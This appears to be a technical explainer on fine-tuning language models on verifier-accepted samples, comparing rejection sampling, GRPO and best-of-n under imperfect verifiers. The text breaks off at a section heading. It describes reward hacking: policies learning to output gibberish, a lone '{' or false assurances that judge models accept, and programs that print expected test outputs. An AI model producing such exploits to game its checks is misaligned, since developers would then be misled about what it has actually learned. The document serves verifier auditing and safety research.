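# Fine-tuning a language model on its own accepted samples when the verifier makes mistakes

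## The training loop and the ways a verifier can be wrong

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and similar methods train a language model on its own answers. The model answers each prompt many times, an automatic checker accepts some of the answers, and further training makes the model more likely to write answers like the accepted ones. Developers use these methods mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer with little compute and nobody has to write solutions by hand.

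The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *verifier* is the system that accepts, rejects or scores a response. It can be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, a test suite for code, a proof checker, or a second language model acting as a judge.

### One round on one prompt

The following example of one training round uses an invented prompt: "Pens come in packs of 3, and a pack costs 2 dollars. How much do 12 pens cost?" The right answer is 8.

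1. The policy writes eight responses, with some randomness in the choice of words so that they differ. Suppose four of them work out that 12 pens make 4 packs, multiply 4 by 2 and end in "8". A fifth finds the 4 packs, then writes "12 − 4 = 8". Two multiply 12 by 2 and end in "24". The last reasons correctly and ends in "eight dollars".
2. The verifier looks for a numeral at the end of each response and compares it with 8. It accepts five responses and rejects three.
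3. The five go into the *accepted set*, and the trainer discards the others.
4. The policy trains on the accepted set by supervised fine-tuning. This method takes a prompt and a target text, and adjusts the model's parameters so that each successive token (a word or a piece of one) of the target becomes more probable.

The verifier made two questionable calls here. It accepted "12 − 4 = 8" and rejected "eight dollars", so the training data includes the first and omits the second, and neither call is noticed. In a real run, the same thing happens over thousands of prompts.

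*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) writes the procedure out formally. Let $S$ be the responses sampled for a prompt $x$, and let $v(y,x)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts response $y$ and 0 if it does not. The accepted set is $S' = \{y \in S : v(y,x) = 1\}$, and fine-tuning moves the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim S'}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

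Every accepted response counts the same, and a rejected response has no direct effect at all.

Several named methods are variants of this round. *Best-of-n* needs no training. It draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score, $y^* = \arg\max_i r(x, y_i)$, where $r$ is the verifier's score. A developer can show that response to a user or keep it as a fine-tuning target. *Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT) is the single round described above. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced it under that name in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled up to 100 solutions per question, dropped those with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations.

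*Self-taught reasoner* loops repeat the round. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced them in *STaR*, where they had a model write out its reasoning before each answer, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to right answers, and sampled again from the improved model. The general name for such repetition is *expert iteration*, an older term that Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) coined in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* for their work on the board game Hex. In their method, a slow tree search (the expert) finds stronger moves than a neural network would choose unaided, the network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. With language models, sampling many responses and filtering them replaces the tree search. The rules of Hex determine who has won a finished game, so training never uses a false result, but a language model's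 verifier can be wrong.

### Policy-gradient training

The main alternative is *policy-gradient training*, a form of reinforcement learning. It uses the verifier's score as a reward and changes the probability of each sampled response accordingly, without first assembling a set of texts to copy. REINFORCE is the simplest such algorithm. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adds a limit on the size of each update and a second network that predicts the expected reward, so that the update depends on whether a response did better or worse than expected.

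That second network takes a lot of memory and compute, and is often as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. Training then makes responses above the average more likely and responses below it less likely. Each response is weighted by its score's distance from the average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

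On the pen prompt, five responses score 1 and three score 0. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each accepted response gets a weight of about +0.77 and each rejected one about −1.29. The update makes the two wrong responses ending in "24" less likely, but it does the same to the correct response ending in "eight dollars". If all eight responses had received the same verdict, every weight would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to that step's update.

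*DeepSeekMath* also puts the methods into one formula. Each of them adds up the gradients of the log-probabilities of some responses, multiplied by a weight, and the differences lie in where the responses come from and what weight each one gets. With the pen prompt's numbers:

| Method | Source of the samples | Weight if accepted | Weight if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | the starting policy, once | 1 | 0 |
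| Expert iteration | the latest policy, once per round | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO | the current policy, throughout training | +0.77 | −1.29 |

Training loops can differ greatly in how often they draw new samples. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, gave RFT and GRPO the same 100 prompts and 19,200 samples each. RFT drew all of its samples from the base model at the start, while GRPO drew 64 from the current policy at each of 300 steps. An iterated version of RFT, run on 73 of the prompts, had only three rounds.

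Many policy-gradient recipes keep the policy near its starting point by penalizing the *KL divergence*, which measures, in nats, how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the starting model's. *DeepSeekMath* includes such a penalty in GRPO, but Chaudhry sets it to zero in training runs.

### False positives, false negatives and exploits

A *false positive* is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct response that it rejects. Both definitions assume a standard of correctness independent of the verifier. The *proxy reward* is the score the verifier gives during training, and the *true reward* is the score a correct verifier, or at least a much stronger one, would give. In practice, researchers approximate the true reward using substitutes such as human experts or a longer test suite, which can also be wrong.

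*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects examples of verifier errors from mathematics and code. A checker that compares strings can produce a false negative by rejecting "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". One audited checker produced false positives by accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference number was 10,000 or larger. In programming, short test suites accept programs that a longer suite rejects, and test suites written by a language model have rejected a repair known to be correct.

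In Gupta and Joshi's reading, whether a verifier tends to accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that judge models accept wrong solutions and rule-based checkers reject correct ones, but Gupta and Joshi find too many exceptions to rely on it.

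Errors also differ in whether they recur. A *random error* is a verdict flipped by chance, regardless of the response. A judge model that samples its verdict may pass a mathematical answer in one run and fail the identical answer in the next. A correct program may time out because the test machine was busy. A *systematic error* depends on the prompt or on some feature of the response, so it recurs whenever that prompt or feature does. The string checker rejects "0.5" every time, and a test suite without an empty-list case passes programs that crash only on empty lists. Few natural errors are purely random (a busy machine fails slow programs more often than fast ones), so researchers who want random error usually inject it by flipping a fixed share of verdicts.

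The distinction between systematic and random errors matters for training because a policy can learn to produce the feature that triggers a systematic error, while random errors have no such feature to learn. The overall error rate doesn't show which kind of error the verifier makes. In controlled experiments with hand-specified error patterns, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that some patterns only delayed learning while others stalled it or made it collapse, and that the overall error rate poorly predicted which would happen.

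An *exploit* is a kind of response that the verifier accepts even though it does not do the task. One example is a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Gupta and Joshi report a more extreme case, in which judge models approved a response that consisted of a single colon. The term does not imply that the model intends to cheat. Some false positives are of little use as exploits, because an answer that is off by one on a large number still takes nearly all the work of solving the problem, whereas a colon takes none. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

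### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The response that reached 8 dollars by writing "12 − 4 = 8" subtracted the number of packs from the number of pens. Whether the verifier was wrong to accept it depends on the purpose of the training. The verdict was correct if only the number matters, but if the aim is a model that reasons soundly, the true reward is zero and the verdict was a false positive. Gupta and Joshi make this choice explicit in their definition of the intended reward. A practical reason to count the response as a false positive is that if a pack cost 3 dollars, the same subtraction would still give 8, but the right answer would be 12.

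Self-taught reasoner loops assume that reasoning that reaches a right answer is, on average, better than reasoning that doesn't. This assumption is less safe when a model can easily be right by luck. Zelikman and colleagues used addition problems, in which a mistake in the working was very likely to make the answer wrong. They also used multiple-choice questions with five options, in which a guess is right about one time in five however poor the reasoning. They found that some responses with correct answers merely restated the condition in the question and declared that the chosen option met it.

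A partial check on the steps can miss unsound reasoning. Yuan and colleagues discarded solutions with incorrect calculations, but "12 − 4 = 8" is correct arithmetic, so the unsound solution would pass. They also removed duplicates, which would make matters worse on this prompt. The four sound solutions use the same equations, so only one would be kept, and the unsound solution would grow from a fifth of the accepted set to half of it.

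### Why imitation might exploit a verifier less, and why it might not

The central question is whether a policy trained to imitate accepted samples exploits its verifier's flaws less than one trained by policy gradient on the same verifier. Many people expect that it does, because imitation copies samples the verifier has already accepted, while policy-gradient training keeps optimizing for acceptance.

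*Whatever Remains Must Be True* points out that RFT is limited to samples from the base model. An exploit that the base model never writes therefore cannot enter the training data, and one that it writes rarely should stay rare. Suppose that half of the samples for some prompt are correct, 1% are exploits, and the verifier accepts both but rejects everything else. The accepted set then contains fifty correct responses for every exploit, and a policy that imitated the set perfectly would write the exploit about 2% of the time. A second round with the same verifier would not change that rate, because every response would now pass.

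Policy-gradient training has no such built-in resting point. Each step samples from the policy that earlier steps have changed, then further reinforces whatever scores above the group's average. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes false positives as "attractors" of the training process when they serve as rewards. Gupta and Joshi likewise infer, from an idealised analysis, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

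The concern is that selection is itself a form of optimization, most clearly in best-of-n. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if the scorer has flaws, taking the top-scoring response can make exploitation worse, and a larger $n$ makes it easier to find an output that the scorer overrates.

Pass/fail filtering has a version of the same problem on hard prompts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that an accepted response is wrong as

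$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\rho},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that a sampled response is right, $\epsilon$ the verifier's false positive rate, and $\rho$ the share of all responses that it accepts. Take a verifier that wrongly accepts 2% of wrong responses and never rejects a right one. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, about 2% of the accepted responses are wrong. On a prompt that it solves once in a hundred tries, the figure is about 66%. Sampling until something passes therefore fills the hard end of the accepted set with the verifier's mistakes, and since one set of parameters serves every prompt, habits learned there can spread to easier ones.

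Repeating the training loop is a further concern. In at least one reported case, a form of expert iteration increased specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the scoring rule but defeats its purpose (*Honesty to Subterfuge*, 2024).

The mathematics also brings the two methods closer together than their names suggest. Zelikman and colleagues observed that if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the policy gradient of the expected reward is

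$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[v(y,x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

in which the factor $v$ deletes every rejected sample. Filtering fresh samples and taking one step of imitation is, up to a scaling factor for each prompt, a policy-gradient step that leaves out the penalty on rejected responses. If imitation is the safer method, then, the safety has to come from how seldom the samples are refreshed, how hard the selection is, how far the policy moves, or how rejected responses are treated, and a developer can change every one of these.

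## Auditing the verifier before sampling

Before training, a developer can estimate what fraction of the accepted responses will be wrong. The estimate requires three numbers for each prompt: the policy's success rate $p$, the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts (the *true positive rate*, TPR), and the share of wrong responses that it accepts (the *false positive rate*, FPR).

### How many accepted samples are correct

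A sampled response is correct and accepted with probability $p \cdot \text{TPR}$, and wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the share of the accepted set that is correct:

$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

*Mining or Synthesis?* gives a formula for the wrong share in the special case where the verifier never rejects a correct response. The table below uses a TPR of 95%, an FPR of 5%, and 1,000 samples per prompt.

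| Success rate on the prompt | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted samples that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row, but hard prompts still produce the worst training data, and an average over all prompts can obscure this. If half the prompts have a success rate of 50% and half have 5%, 88% of all accepted responses are correct. If the developer keeps one accepted response per prompt, so that hard prompts count as much as easy ones, only 72.5% are correct.

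*Odds Law* (2026) restates the result as odds, the number of correct responses for each wrong one. Acceptance multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR, which is 19 here. On the 50% prompt the odds go from 1:1 to 19:1, and on the 5% prompt from 1:19 to 1:1. Lowering the FPR helps more on the 5% prompt, where halving it lifts the correct share from 50% to 67%, while raising the TPR from 95% to 100% lifts it only to 51%. False negatives also shrink the accepted set and can remove a whole style of correct answer from it.

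Drawing more samples doesn't make the accepted ones more reliable. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a procedure that draws $N$ samples and picks one of the accepted ones at random. The chance of a correct response is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, multiplied by the share above. On the 5% prompt, eight samples produce at least one acceptance 55% of the time and 64 samples nearly always do, but the chosen response is right only half the time in both cases. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds the same ceiling for sampling until the verifier accepts something. A larger $N$ does change which prompts enter the training set, by adding ones that the policy rarely solves.

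*Mining or Synthesis?* checked this pattern by having human experts re-grade accepted answers to mathematics problems. The experts judged 28% of accepted responses to be false positives for prompts that needed two attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected response, 35% for prompts that needed three or four, and 49% for those that needed five to eight. These rates are high partly because the experts required a sound solution as well as a matching answer. Two judge models re-graded the hardest group and marked only 24% and 13% of the responses as false positives, so a developer who relied on them would have underestimated the problem.

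The formula treats TPR and FPR as fixed for a given prompt, but the rates on one prompt can differ greatly from the averages over many. A test suite with an average FPR of 5% might accept no wrong programs on nine prompts out of ten and half of the wrong programs on the tenth. Both rates therefore have to be measured on individual prompts.

### Measured errors by type of verifier

**Answer matchers** compare a final answer with an answer key, and most of their errors are false negatives. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested three widely used matchers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. More than 99% of the accepted answers were correct, but the matchers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. They also rejected correct answers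 from stronger models more often, partly because those models solve complex problems whose answers are harder to match.

The 99% is a *precision*, the same quantity as the correct share in the table above, so it depends on the model that wrote the answers. If a matcher with a TPR of 86% reaches 99% precision on a model that is right 80% of the time, its FPR must be about 3.5%. On prompts that a policy solves 5% of the time, only 57% of the answers accepted by the same matcher would be correct.

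Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models re-grade 226,000 responses that a common checker, Prime Verifier, had marked wrong. Both models judged 38.5% of the responses correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. (The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, so it is not a false negative rate, which would be a share of correct ones.) The main cause of the wrong rejections was wording in natural language, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. Early in a GRPO run on hard problems, Prime Verifier marked all eight responses wrong for about half of the prompts, while the two models did so for 35%. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the prompts that account for this difference would contribute nothing to the accepted set, even though the policy can solve them.

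Many of these errors come from trivial configuration details. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four matcher configurations on rewritten versions of correct answers and found that they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2%. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in one configuration, which could reject an answer for ending with a full stop. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of the rewrites. Xin also traced the off-by-one false positives on large numbers to a tolerance of one part in 10,000, which allows 10,001 to be accepted when the right answer is 10,000.

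Test suites often accept wrong programs because they check too few cases. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. An automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and a single attempt succeeded on 18.4%. These figures measure how many tasks have tests that an attacker can get a wrong patch past, which may differ from how often an ordinary policy would produce such a patch.

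Test suites can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and estimated that about 30% of them are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of these, and human engineers, five per task, confirmed faults in 249. Some tests required implementation details that the prompt didn't mention, and some prompts omitted or contradicted what the tests required, so a correct solution could fail. Tests that let incomplete solutions pass were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable, with some tests requiring the exact class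 names used by the original programmers.

**Judge models** tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite one comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a judge model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. With the judge's rates, the formula shows that 71% of accepted samples are correct at a 50% success rate, but only 12% are correct at a 5% success rate.

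Judges also accept text that contains no answer. In another study in the survey, researchers submitted single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought process:" in place of solutions. Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These judges all date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The study also found that larger judges were not reliably safer. Model-based verifiers can also err towards rejection. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, although the wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted solutions. Because error rates vary so much within each type of verifier, a developer needs to measure the error rates of the verifier and configuration that will select the training data.

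### An audit, step by step

1. **Test the verifier on correct answers.** Xin's method needs no human grader. A script takes each reference answer and rewrites it without changing its meaning, for example by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection is then a certain false negative. A script can also change the meaning, for example by adding one to a number, so that any acceptance is a certain false positive. This step also catches verifiers that reject everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that such verifiers caused 88–96% of the false rejections by checkers that language models had written. Running one known-correct solution through each checker would expose them.

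2. **Sample from the untrained policy.** The first accepted set will come from this model, so its mistakes matter more than those of some other model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, drew 16 responses per prompt.

3. **Re-grade the accepted responses with a stronger checker.** This can be a longer test suite, a human expert or a more capable model. Someone should read a sample of the cases in which it disagrees with the verifier, since either can be wrong. A judge model also has to be strong relative to the policy. In an exploratory test by Zhang, two recent judges, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read programs by small models without running them, and separated correct ones from false positives well. Their AUC (the chance of ranking a random correct program above a random wrong one) was between 0.89 and 0.96. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a second large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did much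 worse on programs that the two of them had written. Each scored between 0.59 and 0.64 on its own programs and on the other's, where guessing would give 0.5.

4. **Compute the leakiness of each prompt.** Zhang defines *leakiness* as the share of accepted responses that fail the stronger checker. A prompt with ten accepted responses, of which three fail, has a leakiness of 0.3. The measure is least reliable on hard prompts, because few of their samples pass. If only four responses pass and none of them fails the stronger checker, the true leakiness could still be as high as 0.60 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If only one passes, it could be 0.98.

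5. **Fuzz the verifier.** *Fuzzing* means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs to find the ones that it mishandles. The samples from step 2 reveal only errors that the policy already makes fairly often, while crafted wrong answers can reveal exploits that it might find later.

When step 4 leaves too few accepted responses to count, the acceptance rate itself still carries information. If $s$ is the share of all samples that the verifier accepts, then $s = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$, which rearranges to

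$$p = \frac{s - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

With the rates from the first table, an acceptance rate of 9.5% implies a success rate of 5%. If the verifier accepts 5% of the samples or fewer, false positives alone could explain every acceptance, so the acceptance rate is no evidence that the policy can solve the prompt.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) gives a procedure for the fifth step. A script starts from tasks with known answers and generates wrong responses by category. In mathematics, the categories include responses that mention the right number but end on another, and responses with two conflicting final answers. For code, they include programs that print the expected output without computing it, and programs that handle only the visible tests. The script runs every response through the verifier under test and a stricter one, and logs both verdicts. Any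 response that the first accepts and the second rejects is a candidate exploit for the developer to inspect.

Ray tested this method by planting bugs in three verifiers, which then accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls (structured requests to an outside program) and 56% of the wrong programs. These results show that the method finds bugs, but not how common such bugs are. A test of math-verify, a widely used matcher, gives better evidence of that. The matcher accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right value in passing without marking it as the final answer. These ten count as wrong only if the task requires a marked answer. A stricter matcher rejected all ten and still accepted all 40 correct responses in the set.

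A verifier can also have a low false positive rate because it fails to parse its input. In the same experiment, a checker for tool calls accepted none of the 80 wrong cases, but only because it could not parse any of them. Xin found a milder version of this problem in a matcher that returned no verdict on 13% of correct answers. An audit should therefore count crashes and parsing failures separately from rejections.

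### What training on a leaky test suite did

Zhang tested whether an audit of this kind predicts what happens in training. The study used MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task. One group of training runs received its reward from the original, "leaky" tests, and the other from the extra tests alone, which Zhang calls "hardened". The two groups were otherwise identical. Both used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on the same 250 tasks, with five random seeds per group and no KL penalty. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the analysis and the criteria for success before collecting the data. Zhang then repeated the experiment with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

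The audit of the untrained model predicted which tasks would produce false positives during training. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between a task's leakiness before training and its share of false positives among rewarded responses during training was 0.80 (1 would mean an identical ordering). Controlling for task difficulty lowered it only to 0.79. On the 77 tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded responses were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The correlation was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for Llama.

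The leaky tests did little measurable harm to the trained model. Zhang used the extra tests to score both groups on 292 tasks that neither had trained on, and the hardened group scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin set in advance. During training, however, the leaky group had received 8.37 points more reward, so its training score overstated what it had learned.

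A false positive in these figures is a program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones, but many such programs were not wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 of them in the Qwen runs under written rules and found that 47.6% contained genuine errors, with a confidence interval from 36% to 61%. The others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an invalid test input or a timeout. The estimate started at 68.8% and fell as closer inspection found more programs without genuine errors, so it is worth reading the programs on which the two checkers disagree before trusting the stronger one.

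The share of false positives among rewarded responses did not grow during training. For Qwen, it averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. It stayed flat for Llama and declined slightly for the deepseek model. Zhang then ran the Llama and deepseek models for 800 steps with three seeds each and again found no growth, although a small increase could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

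The untrained models help explain this. Zhang sampled from them and kept only programs that passed the leaky tests but failed the extra ones. The characteristic wrong outputs were already present, and for 9 of the 11 most persistent error types they were at least as common as after training. The errors also came from real attempts to solve the task. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different from one another, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce. When a correct program and a false positive appeared in the same group of samples, GRPO gave both the same weight, so the update did not favour the wrong one.

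These results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and one set of 250 training tasks. They are weak evidence about larger models or longer tasks, where a policy has more ways to find a shortcut. The training was also mild, since both groups improved by less than three points on the held-out MBPP tasks. The 1.5-point margin is large compared with that gain, and Zhang notes that the study could not reliably detect smaller gaps. An exploratory analysis suggested that the leaky group did worse on held-out tasks with leaky tests, but the difference was reversed for the DeepSeek model.

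Zhang trained only with GRPO, so the study doesn't show whether imitation would have done better. It does show that policy-gradient training doesn't amplify every false positive that gets rewarded. The false positive share was at its long-run level from the first steps, so accepted samples from the untrained model would have contained the same kind of errors at about the same rate. When the verifier makes ordinary mistakes like these, imitation may have little exploitation to avoid.

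### Why accuracy on a fixed test set does not predict resistance to exploitation

Huang and colleagues built a two-stage verifier in which a small judge model reviewed the responses that a rule-based matcher had rejected. After they fine-tuned the judge to be more accurate, its precision on a fixed set of rejected responses rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct responses that it recognized rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

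Huang and colleagues used both versions of the judge to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The untuned judge raised the model's average benchmark score to 58.3, compared with 55.1 for the matcher alone. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward jumped after about 450 iterations, but GPT-4o's grading of the same policy showed no similar improvement. The policy had learned to output single characters such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the judge accepted. Its accuracy then fell and the run collapsed.

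To see how widespread the weakness was, they wrote 13 kinds of fake answer and tested them on a range of judges. The table gives the results for four judges and four kinds. A *false assurance* is an opening claim that the answer is known to be correct, and a *fake explanation* is a claim that the answer has been checked.

| Judge | Precision / recall on the fixed set | False assurance accepted | Fake explanation accepted | Empty symbols accepted | Gibberish accepted |
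|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (untuned) | 0.68 / 0.49 | 21.7% | 25.5% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 / 0.62 | 35.0% | 27.6% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| general-verifier | 0.90 / 0.86 | 22.1% | 28.5% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The last two judges have the same precision, but one accepts more than a quarter of the fake explanations and the other almost none. According to Huang and colleagues, the main difference is that xVerify gives its verdict directly, whereas the other three write out their reasoning first, which gives a misleading response more opportunity to steer them. Fuzzing reveals this gap, but it doesn't fully predict which exploits a policy will find. Fine-tuning halved the acceptance of gibberish in this test, yet gibberish was still one of the two exploits that the policy found.

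A fixed test set misses such weaknesses because of how the false positive rate is averaged. If wrong responses of kind $k$ make up a share $q_k$ of all wrong responses, and the verifier accepts a share $f_k$ of them, then

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_k q_k f_k.$$

Suppose the verifier always accepts a lone "{" and one wrong response in 10,000 takes that form. This flaw adds 0.01 percentage points to the measured FPR, too little to detect with a test set of a few thousand responses. But training changes the shares $q_k$, and if the policy comes to write "{" every time, the FPR rises to 100% even though the verifier has not changed. Fine-tuning a judge on ordinary responses can lower the acceptance rate $f_k$ for common mistakes and raise it for rare ones, which improves the test score but makes the judge easier to exploit.

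Gupta and Joshi found some evidence that error rates move this way. In one study, a judge without an answer key caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. They caution that nobody has measured the same effect during reinforcement learning for verifiers that have an answer key. In their survey, they recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

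An audit is more useful for one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning than for a long policy-gradient run. The single round samples only from the audited model, so the measured shares $q_k$ determine the accepted set, apart from exploits too rare to appear in the audit. Expert iteration and GRPO go on to sample from updated models, so the original audit becomes less accurate as training continues.

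## Choosing a selection rule: pass/fail filtering or best-of-n by score

An audit measures the verifier's error rates, but the training data also depend on the rule that turns verdicts into training targets. Pass/fail filtering, the rule in RFT, needs only a verdict on each response. Best-of-n needs a graded score, such as a judge model's rating out of ten, and relies on the verifier to rank the highest-scoring responses correctly.

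### How far each rule moves the policy

Suppose the verifier accepts a share $a$ of the policy's responses to a prompt. Filtering then draws training targets from the policy's own distribution conditioned on acceptance:

$$\pi_{\text{filter}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{a} \text{ if the verifier accepts } y, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Filtering makes every accepted response $1/a$ times as likely as before, where $a$ is the fraction of responses the verifier accepts, so the accepted responses keep their relative proportions. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. This ratio is the same for every accepted response, so the divergence is $-\log a$. On the pen prompt, where the verifier accepted five of eight responses, each accepted response becomes 1.6 times as likely and the divergence is 0.47 nats. If the verifier accepts 1% of responses,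 the divergence is 4.6 nats.

The number of samples does not appear in this formula, so drawing 1,000 responses instead of ten gives the developer more training examples from the same distribution.

Best-of-n behaves differently, because its distribution moves with $n$. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a random response scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns $y$ when all $n$ responses score no higher than $y$ but not all of them score lower. If no two different responses share a score, this happens with probability

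$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

Many papers give the resulting KL divergence as

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.84 nats at $n = 16$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not always the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when any single response is so rare that the $n$ samples are unlikely to contain the same text twice, as with long solutions.

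Ties also limit the divergence. If the score is only 0 or 1 and ties are broken at random, best-of-n returns a random accepted response whenever there is one. As $n$ grows, it approaches the pass/fail filter, and its divergence levels off at $-\log a$.

Best-of-n can make a response at most $n$ times likelier, because the selected response must be among the $n$ samples, and the chance that a given response appears there is at most $n$ times its original probability. This cap is more informative about exploits than the KL divergence, which is an average over responses. Best-of-16 and a filter that accepts 16% of responses both move the distribution by 1.84 nats, but the filter makes each accepted response only 6.3 times likelier, while best-of-16 can make the highest-scoring one nearly 16 times likelier.

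### An exploit with the top score

Suppose the policy writes an exploit once in a thousand samples, and the exploit outscores every honest response. Best-of-n selects it whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. The table compares this with a filter that accepts half of all responses, including the exploit.

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence of best-of-n (nats) | Chance that best-of-n selects the exploit | Exploit's share of the filtered set |
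|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63.2% | 0.2% |

The filter does well here because its threshold is lenient. If the threshold is raised until only the top sixteenth of responses pass, exploits make up 1.6% of the accepted set, the same as with best-of-16. If only the top thousandth pass, every accepted response is an exploit, which is worse than best-of-1,000. Filtering therefore limits exploitation only if the threshold is well below the scores that exploits get.

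A large $n$ also favors the exploit only if almost no responses score higher. Suppose 1% of responses are honest and outscore it. Best-of-n then selects the exploit 1.4% of the time at $n = 16$ and 3.5% at $n = 100$, but almost never at $n = 1{,}000$, because the samples nearly always include one of the higher-scoring responses.

Such a flaw can go unnoticed when $n$ is small. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that if two verifiers differ only in how they treat the top share $\delta$ of scores, their best-of-n accuracies differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$. A flaw in the top 0.1% therefore has little effect until $n$ approaches 1,000, and a pilot run with four samples per prompt would almost certainly miss it.

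### What the ROC curve determines

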